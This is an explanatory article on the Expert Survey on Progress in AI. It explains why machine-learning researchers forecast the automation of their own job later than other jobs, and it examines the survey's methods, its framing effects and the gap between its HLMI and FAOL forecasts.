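# Expert surveys that place the AI researcher among the last jobs to be automated

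## What the surveys asked and what they found about AI researchers' jobs

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys about how fast artificial intelligence will advance and what its effects will be. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, surveying people who publish at the leading machine-learning conferences. In one set of questions, about whole jobs, respondents estimate when machines will be able to do the work of a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher better and more cheaply than people. They put the AI researcher last. In 2016 they estimated about a decade for truck driving, a little under four decades for surgery and, depending on where in the world they had studied, 80 to 124 years for their own occupation. By 2023 the estimated date for AI researchers was earlier, but still later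 than the dates for the other three jobs.

Employees and leaders at the companies that train the most capable AI models now talk about automating AI research within a few years. Both they and the survey respondents know the work firsthand, so their disagreement is strange. One group may be wrong by many decades, or the two may be predicting different events. To tell which, readers need to know what AI Impacts asked and whom it surveyed.

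### The four rounds

AI Impacts ran the first round with researchers at Oxford and Yale between 3 May and 28 June 2016. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) set out to survey everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the field's main conferences. They contacted 1,634 researchers and 352 replied, a response rate of 21%. About four in five respondents worked in academia. The questionnaire took about twelve minutes, and respondents were paid. The invitation did not mention the topic, so that people with strong views on it would have no special reason to take part. In *FAQ*, a later post on the survey's methods, Grace recalls that the paper was the sixteenth most discussed in the world in 2017.

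AI Impacts ran the second round six years later, between 12 June and 3 August 2022. It surveyed a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021; the other half of the addresses went to a different survey. 738 people (17%) replied, and 536 of them finished the survey. AI Impacts reported the results in a blog post that Grace herself calls terse.

The third round, in October 2023, was much larger. AI Impacts took names from the 2022 papers at six venues instead of two, adding the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* to NeurIPS and ICML. It found email addresses for 20,066 of about 21,800 names. Of those addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people replied (15%). Before the main mailing, AI Impacts tried the survey on two small groups and offered people in one of them $50 each. That group answered at a substantially higher rate,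 so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) presented the results as a preprint in January 2024. The journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), published under the same title in October 2025, also covers the 2022 round.

Tripling the number of venues does not seem to have spoiled the comparison with earlier years. In the journal paper, Grace and colleagues compare respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with respondents from the four added venues. The two groups' 50% dates for "AI researcher" differ by less than half a year. Their dates for the automation of every job differ by about six years, which is small for a forecast that reaches into the next century.

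AI Impacts collected the fourth set of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues. Of these, 2,052 replied, about 10%, and 1,580 remained in the analysis after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. A Czech article, Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives the same months and response rate. The newest ESPAI answers predate every AI system released in 2025 or 2026. Researchers at the leading AI companies are also probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at these venues.

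According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a page on the group's website, nearly all the questions match those of 2016 and 2022. Changes in the forecast dates across the first three rounds are therefore unlikely to come from changes in the questions.

The job forecasts come from far fewer people than the survey totals of 352, 738 and 2,778. To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts shows each respondent a random selection of the questions. Most see a question about tasks, and only a minority see the block about jobs. The last question in that block received 97 answers in 2016, 202 in 2022 and 774 in 2023, each time a little over a quarter of the respondents. The 2016 result about AI researchers, which first made the point famous, comes from roughly a hundred people.

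### What the respondents had to date

Before giving any dates, respondents read that an occupation becomes *fully automatable* "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply ...". They were told to ignore any part of a job in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a member of a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

"Unaided" is a hard condition to meet. A laboratory might dismiss nine-tenths of its staff and have software write all the code and run all the experiments. If it still needed three scientists to choose the questions and check the results, the job of AI researcher would not be fully automatable there. The "more cheaply" condition would also rule out a system that did better research than a person but cost ten times the person's salary.

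In another respect the definition is lenient, since it does not require anyone to use the machines. A job can be fully automatable while people still do it. Hospitals might keep their surgeons for decades after machines could replace them, because the law requires it or patients prefer it, but this should not affect a respondent's answer. Likewise, if respondents followed the instruction, slow managers, cautious regulators and tenured professors cannot explain the late date they gave for AI research. It is harder to know whether they did follow it, since someone thinking about the end of a profession may well imagine that nobody does the job any more, whatever the instructions.

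The survey also has two milestones for machines outperforming people at all work. *Full automation of labor* (FAOL) is reached when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that for any job, one could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. For HLMI, but not for the jobs, respondents also had to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption.

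HLMI is a demanding standard even for such surveys. For the first round, Grace and colleagues started from the definition in an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which described a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They changed "most" to "all", replaced professions with tasks, and added the condition on cost. Other things equal, the stricter definition should produce later dates than earlier surveys did.

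A separate set of questions covers narrow tasks (39 in 2023), such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. The test for tasks is looser than the one for jobs. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a system to do it within a year if it chose to, and the system does not generally have to be cheaper than a person. Forecast dates for tasks and jobs therefore measure somewhat different things, even when the task is a large part of the job.

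The *50% date* for any of these milestones is the year by which a forecast gives it an even chance of being possible. To get one date for a whole group, AI Impacts fits a curve to each respondent's answers and averages the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines both steps in detail.

### The occupation questions

Respondents assigned the questions about jobs were asked when four occupations would become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher, in that order. For each occupation they gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the respondents supplied years for set probabilities, and half supplied probabilities for set years. They then named an existing human occupation that they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable, and answered the same question about it. The final question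 was about full automation of labor (FAOL).

In total, respondents had to give eighteen numbers about six events, in a questionnaire that Grace and colleagues estimated would take a median of 16 minutes. That is too little time to work out a theory of the labour market, so the answers are quick judgments by well-informed people. It would be a mistake to treat any one of them as a considered view of the year 2100.

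The journal paper gives a long description of each of the 39 tasks, down to what sort of website a machine must build or which rules a replication of a study must meet, but it lists the four jobs by title only. "Truck driver" is fairly clear. "AI researcher" could mean someone who writes training code, someone who designs experiments, or the head of a group who decides what others work on and raises the money for it. Respondents would naturally think of their own work, and how late they expected the job to be automated may depend a good deal on which of these roles they had in mind.

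The optional question that respondents skipped most often asked for the number of years until the job of AI researcher would be fully automatable. About 90% of those asked for a number of years answered, compared with an average of 96% across the survey. Some may have found it hard to estimate when their own occupation would be automated, and others may have thought that no number of years was a suitable answer. The gap is too small to change the result much.

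### The dates

The table gives the 50% date for each milestone in each round, or the narrowest range that the published results allow.

| Milestone | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2027 | 2030s | 2030s | – |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | 2030s | 2030s | – |
| Surgeon | 2053 | after 2053 | after 2053 | – |
| AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, by region | 13 to 48 years later than in 2023 | after surgeon, before 2116 | – |
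| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

The ranges are inferred from charts, because Grace and colleagues plot the four jobs for 2022 and 2023 without printing the years. One 2023 chart lists the milestones from earliest to latest. HLMI, surgeon and AI researcher appear near the end, in that order, and FAOL is last. The 2023 date for AI researchers must therefore be between the date for surgeons, which was later than the 2053 of the first round, and the FAOL date of 2116. Another chart ranks the milestones by how many years earlier their dates became between 2022 and 2023. AI researcher is between HLMI, which moved 13 years earlier, and FAOL, which moved 48 years earlier, so its date moved between 13 and 48 years earlier.

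For the 2024 round, Portfolio reports dates for HLMI and FAOL but not for individual jobs. Given the trend in the other two rows, the date for AI researchers probably moved earlier again, but that is a guess.

Two of the numbers vary slightly within or between publications, but the differences don't affect the argument. For FAOL in 2016, the journal paper gives 2136 in its text and 2138 in a table. The 2017 paper has the same discrepancy in years from 2016, with 120 in its abstract and 122 in its main text. For HLMI in 2022, Portfolio gives 2059 and the journal paper gives 2060.

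The date by which respondents saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year and another five in the year after that. Measured from the time of each survey, the wait shrank from 45 years to 18. The date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier, then another 18 years earlier. In every survey it was more than 50 years after the HLMI date, although the two definitions describe nearly the same thing. Similarly, respondents in 2023 as a group expected machines to outperform people at every task before machines could do an AI researcher's job.

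A 50% date also does not show how widely each forecast is spread. In 2023 the aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. It also gave a 10% chance of FAOL, the automation of all labour, by 2037, although its 50% date for FAOL was 2116. Such a forecast is better described as very uncertain with a late midpoint than as a prediction that FAOL will arrive in the twenty-second century.

### The 2016 answers by region

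In the first round, Grace and colleagues broke down the job forecasts by the region where respondents took their undergraduate degree, a rough proxy for where they came from. These are the most precise published figures for the AI researcher. The table shows the median forecasts in years from 2016.

| Milestone | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13.2 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
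| Retail salesperson | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.0 |
| Surgeon | 46.4 | 41.0 | 31.4 |
| AI researcher | 80.0 | 123.6 | 109.0 |
| FAOL | 130.8 | 168.6 | 104.2 |

All three groups expected AI researchers to be automated far later than workers in the other named jobs, so the ranking does not depend on one optimistic or pessimistic part of the sample. The groups' estimates differ by more than forty years for AI researchers, but by no more than three for truck drivers. The lowest estimate for AI researchers, 80 years from the Europeans, is well above the highest for any other named job, the Europeans' 46 years for surgeons. North Americans gave AI researchers about three times as long as surgeons and nearly twelve times as long as truck drivers.

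Respondents who had studied in Asia tended to expect everything sooner. They put HLMI 30 years away, compared with 74 for North Americans, and gave the earliest dates for truck drivers, salespeople and surgeons. For AI researchers, however, the Europeans gave the earliest date, by 29 years.

The Asian column also contains a contradiction. Its median is 109 years for AI researcher and 104 years for the automation of all occupations, but AI researcher is an occupation, so it cannot become automatable five years after every occupation has. About a hundred people answered the whole block, spread over three regions and a remainder, so each column comes from a few dozen respondents at most. A handful of extreme answers can shift a median by years, so the decimals are not meaningful. Despite this noise, there is a clear gap between a job that respondents expected to be automated within about a decade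 and a half and one that they expected to last for most of a century or longer.

### How the dates moved

Between the 2016 survey and the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the predicted dates for automating the jobs of truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons all moved later, while the date for AI researchers, which had been the furthest away, moved earlier.

The later surveys repeated 18 narrow tasks from 2016, and respondents gave later dates for 15 of them. In 2016 respondents expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers by 2027, but those in 2022 and 2023 did not expect this until the 2030s. The 2023 chart places truck driver slightly after retail salesperson, the reverse of the 2016 order. Respondents had become more cautious about most near-term developments but less cautious about AI research, which fits badly with the idea that they simply grew more excited about AI as the systems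 improved.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast dates for all four jobs moved earlier, but by very different amounts. Grace and colleagues tested the change among respondents who gave years for set probabilities, after trimming the most extreme answers at both ends. The average number of years until a 50% chance of automation fell by about 22 for AI researcher, with a confidence interval from 9 to 35. It fell by about 6 for surgeon and 3 or 4 for retail salesperson, and did not measurably change for truck driver. The largest falls in this set of questions were for the two most distant items, the job that respondents named themselves (32 years) and FAOL (38 years).

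This has two possible explanations. One is that respondents revised their forecasts in response to ChatGPT, which appeared between the two surveys and could write passable code and prose, abilities more relevant to an AI researcher's work than to a truck driver's. The other is that respondents had no settled opinion about remote events and shifted all those forecasts in the same direction, which would explain why the fall in the forecast dates grew roughly with how far away they were. The forecast for salespeople slightly favours the second explanation, since a fluent chatbot is surely relevant to selling, yet the date for that job moved by only a few years.

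On either reading, a group's estimate that drops by more than a decade in little over a year was never accurate to the decade, and there is no more reason to expect the 2023 figure to be stable than the one it replaced. The ranking is more stable, with AI researcher last of the four jobs in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though each survey had new respondents and the 2023 survey drew them from a wider range of venues.

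### Last of four

AI Impacts chose four occupations, and AI researcher came last of the four. That does not quite support the often-repeated claim that AI researchers expect to be among the last workers whom machines could replace. Respondents gave no dates for nurses, judges or plumbers, for example, so the answers don't show where the AI researcher would rank in a list of fifty jobs. The other three occupations were also easy to rank ahead of AI researcher, because driving and selling are common targets of automation and surgery is at least a physical skill with a clear measure of success.

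As a group, the respondents evidently expected some other occupation to become automatable after their own. In 2023, their forecast date for AI researcher was earlier than their date for full automation of labor (FAOL), which requires every occupation to be automatable.

Grace and colleagues sorted the answers that respondents wrote in the blank in 2023 into the occupational groups of O*NET, the US government's catalogue of jobs. The largest group was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, followed by "Life, Physical, and Social Science" with 77, healthcare practitioners and technical staff with 56, management with 49, and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media with 39.

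Research and technical work leads the list, ahead of medicine, management and the arts. The two leading groups account for 168 of the 312 answers in the top five. Skilled manual trades are absent from those five groups, although an electrician's job might seem safer than a programmer's now that AI systems can write software.

When computer scientists were asked for the most durable occupation they could think of, they most often named something in computing and mathematics. It is unclear how many of the 91 wrote "AI researcher", because the answers are counted by group and this group also includes programmers, statisticians and mathematicians. The previous question had asked them to date the automation of the AI researcher, which may have kept that job in mind or prompted them to look for a different answer. At the least, the late date for AI researcher in the fixed list was not just a result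 of the other three occupations listed, since many respondents still picked work close to their own when they could name any occupation.

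## How individual answers become a single forecast date

AI Impacts calculates the survey's headline dates, such as 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), using the same method for every task, job and milestone. The details of the method make little difference for a milestone that most respondents expect fairly soon, but they can move the date by decades for one that many respondents place in the next century or later.

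### From three answers to a curve

A respondent might give HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. These were the median answers in 2023 among people who supplied years for set probabilities. The three answers don't show what this person thinks about year 30, but AI Impacts needs a probability for every year to combine people who answered about different years. So it draws a smooth curve as close as possible to the three points.

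The curve is a gamma distribution, a standard model for waiting times, with one parameter for shape and one for time scale. AI Impacts fits the curve by least squares, choosing the shape and scale that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the respondent's probabilities and the curve's at the three points. The example above is easy to fit, since a gamma curve with a shape of about 1.6 passes within one percentage point of all three answers.

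Before fitting anything, Grace and colleagues convert calendar years into waiting times, so that "2033" becomes 10 years in the 2023 survey, and discard answers that make no sense as forecasts. The two largest groups of discarded answers in 2023 were incomplete ones (568) and ones that gave the event a lower probability of having happened by a later date than by an earlier one (555), which is impossible. In all, they discarded about 1,350 of 17,793 answers, or under 8%.

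AI Impacts then averages the curves. If F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that a milestone is feasible within t years, F₂(t) the second's, and so on up to respondent N, the mean curve is

F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

and the 50% date is the year in which F̄(t) reaches one half. For HLMI in 2023 the curve got there after 24 years.

The result can differ from the date a typical respondent would give. If all respondents were certain of their dates, each curve would jump from 0 to 1 in a single year. The mean curve would then show the share of respondents whose date had passed, and it would reach 50% at the median respondent's date. But real respondents are unsure, and one might give a milestone a 30% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2150. That answer raises the mean curve a little early on and still leaves a 40% chance that the milestone hasn't happened by 2150. Many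 such answers make the mean curve start rising early and take a very long time to reach 100%.

AI Impacts averages respondents' probabilities for each year, so one respondent among N can move the curve in any year by at most 1/N. Averaging the years they give wouldn't produce a usable forecast, because a few respondents write enormous numbers. In the raw answers Adamczewski lists for when full automation of labor (FAOL) will have an even chance, the median is 70 years and the mean is 784,000 years.

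### Two ways of asking

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of two framings for the whole survey. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, it asks in how many years a milestone will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Under the fixed-years framing, it asks how probable the milestone is within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last figure is 40 years, a mistake from an earlier round that AI Impacts kept for consistency.

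Because the assignment is random, the two groups should hold similar opinions, but their HLMI forecasts in the 2023 survey differ by a factor of two. The aggregate forecast reaches 50% after 34 years among the 837 people given fixed years and after 17 years among the 875 given fixed probabilities. AI Impacts' headline date would have been 2057 if it had used only the fixed-years wording and 2040 if it had used only the fixed-probabilities wording. This difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined HLMI date moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That movement was still real, since even the fixed-years group's 34 years is shorter than the combined 37 years in the 2022 survey.

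This gap also appears in the raw answers, which Adamczewski gives for HLMI and FAOL, so the curve fitting does not create it. The table shows the median answer for each question, with the 15th and 85th percentiles in brackets.

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 (2 to 20) | 40 (10 to 100) |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 (7 to 50) | 70 (20 to 200) |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 (15 to 100) | 100 (35 to 500) |
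| Chance within 10 years | 10% (0 to 50%) | 0% (0 to 10%) |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% (4 to 75%) | 2% (0 to 30%) |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 (FAOL) | 50% (10 to 95%) | 10% (0 to 60%) |

The median forecast for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 20 years away when respondents were asked for a year, but 40 years away when they were asked for a probability. The form of the question also affected forecasts about jobs. When AI Impacts asked how long it would be until the job of retail salesperson had an even chance of being fully automatable, about 85% of respondents answered 20 years or less. When it asked others for the chance of this happening within 20 years, the median answer was only 50%.

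In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues found later forecasts when they asked how likely an event was by fixed years than when they asked how many years it would take to reach fixed probabilities. One plausible cause is that "In how many years will this be 90% likely?" presupposes that it will be 90% likely at some point. A sceptic has to reject that question by writing "never", but can answer the fixed-years question by giving a small percentage for each of the three years.

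Some respondents may also have misread the fixed-years question. A person might think the three answers should add up to 100, and enter 20, 30 and 50 to mean a 20% chance in the first ten years, 30% in the second ten and 50% after that. AI Impacts reads those numbers as cumulative probabilities, which puts the 50% chance at 50 years instead of 20. Grace and colleagues removed answers that summed to 100, but only from people who had also given falling probabilities on another question, so anyone whose shares always rose stayed in. The number of people who made this mistake is unknown, but it could only occur with the fixed-years question, and in this example it makes the forecast later.

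### Dates more than fifty years away

The 2023 aggregate forecast put the 50% date for FAOL 93 years away, but AI Impacts asked the fixed-years group only about the next 50 years. On average, these respondents gave FAOL about a 25% chance within that time. Their part of the aggregate forecast after 2073 comes entirely from the tail of the gamma curve.

The 50% date then depends on how the group's average probability is assumed to change after year 50. If it kept rising at the pace it had between year 20 and year 50, it would reach one half after about 110 years. If many of the doubters think that machines will never be able to do some jobs, it would never reach one half. At least 15% of the group put the chance within 50 years at zero, and their three answers of zero fit a curve that starts to rise in year 80 just as well as one that starts in year 8,000. The late part of the forecast for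 these respondents therefore comes from the fitting routine rather than from their answers.

Respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing could name any number of years, so for most of them the curve interpolates between their answers rather than extrapolating past the last one. Their median answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 70 years, which corresponds to 2093, 23 years before the published date.

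The question about AI researchers uses the same horizons of 10, 20 and 50 years. If the 50% date for this job in the 2023 round is later than 2073, it also depends partly on extrapolation. The dates from the 2016 round were even later.

### Respondents who answer "never"

Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity" when asked for a number of years. In 2022 Grace and colleagues replaced such answers with the largest number of years any other respondent had given. In 2023 they replaced them with 100,000,000 years, and they report that the exact size of this bound made no difference to the results.

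This is expected, because a curve that begins to rise in a hundred thousand years and one that begins to rise in a hundred million are both flat at zero for the next few centuries, so the mean curve is the same over that period. The number of respondents with flat curves does matter a great deal. Each of them counts towards N but adds nothing to the sum, so the other respondents' curves have to be well past 50% before the average reaches 50%.

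An invented example gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose that a share q of respondents say "never" and that all the rest follow the same exponential curve (the simplest gamma curve, with a constant chance per year) with a median of 20 years. The 50% date is then the t that solves

(1 − q) × (1 − 2^(−t/20)) = 1/2

If no one says "never", the mean curve reaches 50% in 20 years, and that is the forecast date. If 20% say "never", the date is about 28 years away, and if 40% do, about 52 years, even though the other respondents' answers stay the same. Once half the sample says "never", the mean curve cannot reach 50%, so there is no date.

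Hardly anyone in the survey took such a strong position outright. Among people asked for the year in which FAOL would be 90% likely, the mean answer was 1.01 million years. "Never" was coded as 100 million years, so one such answer per hundred respondents is enough to produce a mean of a million, and at most about 1% can have written it. In the invented example, 1% of respondents answering "never" moves the date by a few months.

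A much larger group comes close to "never" without writing it. Adamczewski plotted the distribution of respondents' fitted probabilities for FAOL in particular years. For 2080 and 2100, they form two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. By 2500 a majority regard FAOL as nearly certain, but a sizeable minority still do not. With the original method, the mean curve in his reanalysis reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% only in 2843. The rise from 50% to 80% takes more than seven centuries, which is roughly what happens when a large minority contributes almost nothing to the mean. The date of 2116 is therefore a poor guide to what people in either cluster expect.

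Some of the people who skipped the fixed-probabilities question about AI researchers may also have thought the job would never be automatable. If all of the 9.7% who skipped it thought so, adding them would lengthen the wait in the exponential example from 20 years to a little over 23. Even this extreme assumption changes the forecast much less than the choice of framing does.

### Other ways of doing the calculation

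Adamczewski rewrote the analysis of the 2023 data from scratch and varied it one step at a time, starting with the gamma curve. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot pass through every possible set of three points and sometimes departs from the respondent's answers. He judged the fit extremely poor in more than 15% of cases. One respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150years, but the fitted curve put the probability at 99.98%. Least squares allows this because it penalizes an error of a few percentage points equally near certainty and near 50%, even though a one-in-ten chance of failure is very different from one in several thousand.

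He tried log loss, an error measure that penalizes such mistakes, as well as other standard families of curves and flexible curves of his own that pass exactly through all three points. The aggregate forecasts barely changed. He admits that he does not fully understand why, but most of the gamma curves already fit acceptably, and the bad fits missed the 10% or 90% point but never the 50% point.

Replacing the mean with the median has a much bigger effect. The aggregate for each year is then the middle respondent's probability, however far above or below it the others are. For HLMI, FAOL and all four jobs, including AI researcher, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it. The median therefore gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones, which makes the overall forecast look more confident. When opinion splits into two clusters, as it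 does for FAOL, the median can also rise steeply as soon as a few respondents in the middle move from the low cluster to the high one.

It is hard to say which of the two is right. Adamczewski prefers the median, but only because it gives the same answer whether it is taken over years or over probabilities, and he rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". He also considered taking the geometric mean of the odds, which has some theoretical support because it gives extreme forecasts more weight. If one person's forecast drops from 1% to 0.1% while another's stays at 10%, the ordinary mean drops only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric method's result drops from 3.2% to 1.0%. In the survey data, however, so many curves are practically at 0 or 1 that the geometric method's result ends up at one extreme or the other.

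Because HLMI and FAOL describe nearly the same event, Adamczewski also pools the two sets of answers, with equal weight, into one headline forecast. Grace (2022) had already acknowledged in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that leaving out the FAOL answers biased that round's headline figure. Using the pooled answers, flexible curves and the median, Adamczewski gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. His 50% date, which is based on the existing survey answers, is 26 years later than the published HLMI date and 43 years earlier than the published FAOL date.

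He also shows how far respondents disagree, which the published charts make easy to miss. The shaded band in those charts is a confidence interval for the mean curve, so it narrows as the sample grows, even if respondents disagree as much as before. The middle half of the pooled respondents gave probabilities ranging from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for full automation by 2103.

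Several of the survey's findings do not depend on the gamma curve or on the averaging. The framing effect appears in the raw answers. FAOL is still much later than HLMI with Adamczewski's curves and the median. The shift towards earlier dates between 2022 and 2023 also appears in Grace and colleagues' trimmed comparison, which used the years respondents typed in rather than the fitted curves. In that comparison, the wait for an even chance of HLMI fell by about 12 years, close to the 13 in the aggregate forecast.

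The order of the four jobs is probably also reliable, because the same people answered all four questions under the same framing, and a change of method that moves one job's date tends to move the others in the same direction. The forecast year for AI researchers is much less reliable, because it depends on the mix of framings, the choice between mean and median, and possibly the shape of a curve beyond the last year respondents were asked about. Grace advises treating the survey's forecasts as rough estimates.

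Adamczewski wrote in 2024 that AI Impacts planned to use his code for future rounds. The code can reproduce the original method, but if AI Impacts also used his median for the 2024 answers, some of the change in the forecast dates since 2023 would come from the new calculation rather than from the respondents' answers.

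## Why whole jobs are forecast later than the tasks in them

In all four rounds of the survey, respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) decades before full automation of labor (FAOL). HLMI is the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and FAOL is the point at which every occupation is fully automatable. The gap between the two forecasts was 104 years in 2022 and 56 in 2024. This is puzzling because once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, no occupation should remain that people do better. The forecast for AI researchers raises the same puzzle, because in 2023 it also came after the forecast for HLMI.

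### A gap in the wrong direction

An occupation consists of tasks, so a world with HLMI is also a world with FAOL. For any year t, then,

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

and the 50% date for FAOL should be the same as the date for HLMI, or earlier. The wording leaves little room for escape. In defining FAOL, AI Impacts refers to the work of any occupation as "the task", so the definition itself treats an occupation as a task. It is also enough for FAOL that the machines could be built, which if anything makes it the easier of the two milestones.

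Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, describe the two questions in the 2016 survey as logically equivalent. Grace and colleagues call the gap between the answers surprising and write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." According to Portfolio, the survey researchers still find it unclear after the 2024 answers why the gap is so large, though they think differences in the definitions and questions may explain part of it.

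The table counts both waits from the calendar year of each survey, so a figure may differ from the published one by a year or two.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until HLMI | 45 | 38 | 24 | 18 |
| Years until FAOL | 120 | 142 | 93 | 74 |
| Gap in years | 75 | 104 | 69 | 56 |
| FAOL wait divided by HLMI wait | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.1 |

The gap has nearly halved in years since 2022, but as a ratio it has grown in every round. Both waits are therefore getting shorter, but respondents are not resolving the inconsistency. The dates for a 10% chance follow a similar pattern. In 2023 they were 4 years away for HLMI and 14 for FAOL, and in 2022 they were 7 and 28 years away. The questions about jobs seem to stretch the whole forecast by a factor of three or four. A fixed delay, such as extra time to build robots, would add about the same number of years at both probability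 levels.

Differences between the two groups of respondents cannot explain this gap. AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent either the HLMI question or the block about jobs, and in 2023 it analysed 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. People in two random samples from one population should hold similar opinions on average, and sampling error does not produce a gap of more than half a century in the same direction four times in a row. Because nobody answered both questions, the gap does not mean that any individual respondent contradicted themselves.

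AI Impacts evidently saw the two sets of questions as two ways to get the same forecast. In the questionnaire for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the block about jobs has the internal label "HLMI via jobs".

### Three pieces of machine-learning research

In 2023 AI Impacts added seven tasks to the survey, three of which are part of a machine-learning researcher's job. About 250 people answered the question about each. All three require the machine to work "without more input from humans".

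| Milestone | What the machine has to do | 50% date in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a language model | Starting from a one-sentence description, download an open-source language model and train it further, so that it scores better on "some predetermined benchmark metric" | by 2028 |
| Replicate a paper | Repeat a study published at a leading machine-learning conference, to the standard of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, in which researchers try to reproduce published results | 2035 |
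| Run a study and write the paper | Starting from a one-sentence research question, "conduct a study that would inform the answer", and write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference could accept | 2042 |
| AI researcher | Do the whole job better and more cheaply than human workers | after 2053, before 2116 |

Respondents thus expected machines to write acceptable conference papers on their own at least a decade, and perhaps several decades, before machines could replace the people who write them. Taken alone, that view is reasonable, because the test for tasks is easier to meet. It sets no limit on cost, so a system that spent a very large sum on each paper would pass. The paper only has to be good enough for acceptance, whereas the job requires machines to be better than the people who now do it. The task also leaves somebody else to supply the research question.

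Another answer in the survey suggests that choosing the question does not add many decades, though it may be the hardest part of research. One of the mathematical tasks is to routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, "including generating the theorems to prove". Grace and colleagues put its 50% date 22 years away, in 2045, three years after the date for the machine-learning paper. The comparison is loose because the subject is different and mostly different people answered. Still, respondents did not expect choosing one's own problems to hold machines up until the next century.

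HLMI has a 50% date of 2047, five years after the date for the paper. It covers every task, including choosing research questions, supervising students and deciding which experiments get computer time. Taken literally, the forecasts imply a period of at least six years in which machines are better and cheaper at everything an AI researcher does but cannot do an AI researcher's job.

Solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics has a 50% date of 2050, which is also three years later than the date for "every task" (HLMI). This is not quite a contradiction, because people have not solved these problems either, and three years is a small difference in forecasts this noisy. The 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL is far too large to dismiss in the same way.

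### When machines have to master every part

A job is fully automatable only once machines can do its hardest part, and for this reason alone it becomes automatable later than most of its tasks. Suppose an AI researcher's job has ten parts, and machines have a 90% chance of being able to do each one by some year, independently of the others. The chance that they can do all ten by then is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For the whole job to have a 50% chance, each part would need a chance of about 93%.

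The delay can be long. Suppose that each of the ten parts has the same chance of becoming feasible in any given year, with a median wait of 12 years, the survey's figure for replicating a paper. The probability that machines can do all ten within t years is

(1 − 2^(−t/12))^10

which reaches one half after about 47 years. Someone could believe that each part of the job was about a decade away and the whole job nearly half a century away without making any mistake.

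Assuming independence overstates the delay, however. The advances that let a machine write better code would probably also help it design experiments and notice errors in its results. If all ten parts depended on the same advance, they would be automated together, and the whole job would be automated in 12 years. The real figure should be between 12 and 47 years. The study-and-paper task combines several parts, including coding, running experiments, interpreting the results and writing, and respondents still expected it to be automated by 2042.

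This arithmetic can explain why the job is forecast later than the paper, but not why it is forecast later than HLMI. HLMI has more parts than any job, since it includes everything that AI researchers, surgeons and electricians do. If the need to master every part delays AI research until 2070, it must delay HLMI at least as long. Respondents who gave early dates for HLMI cannot have reasoned this way about "every task", even if other respondents reasoned this way about jobs.

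Someone has to fit a job's tasks together, which takes skill and effort. Ten machines that each beat a person at one task could still do the job badly if handing work from one to the next wasted time and money. A defender of the forecasts might conclude that a job is more than its tasks, but people already do this fitting together, so it is hard to see why it should not count as a task.

### What else differs between the questions

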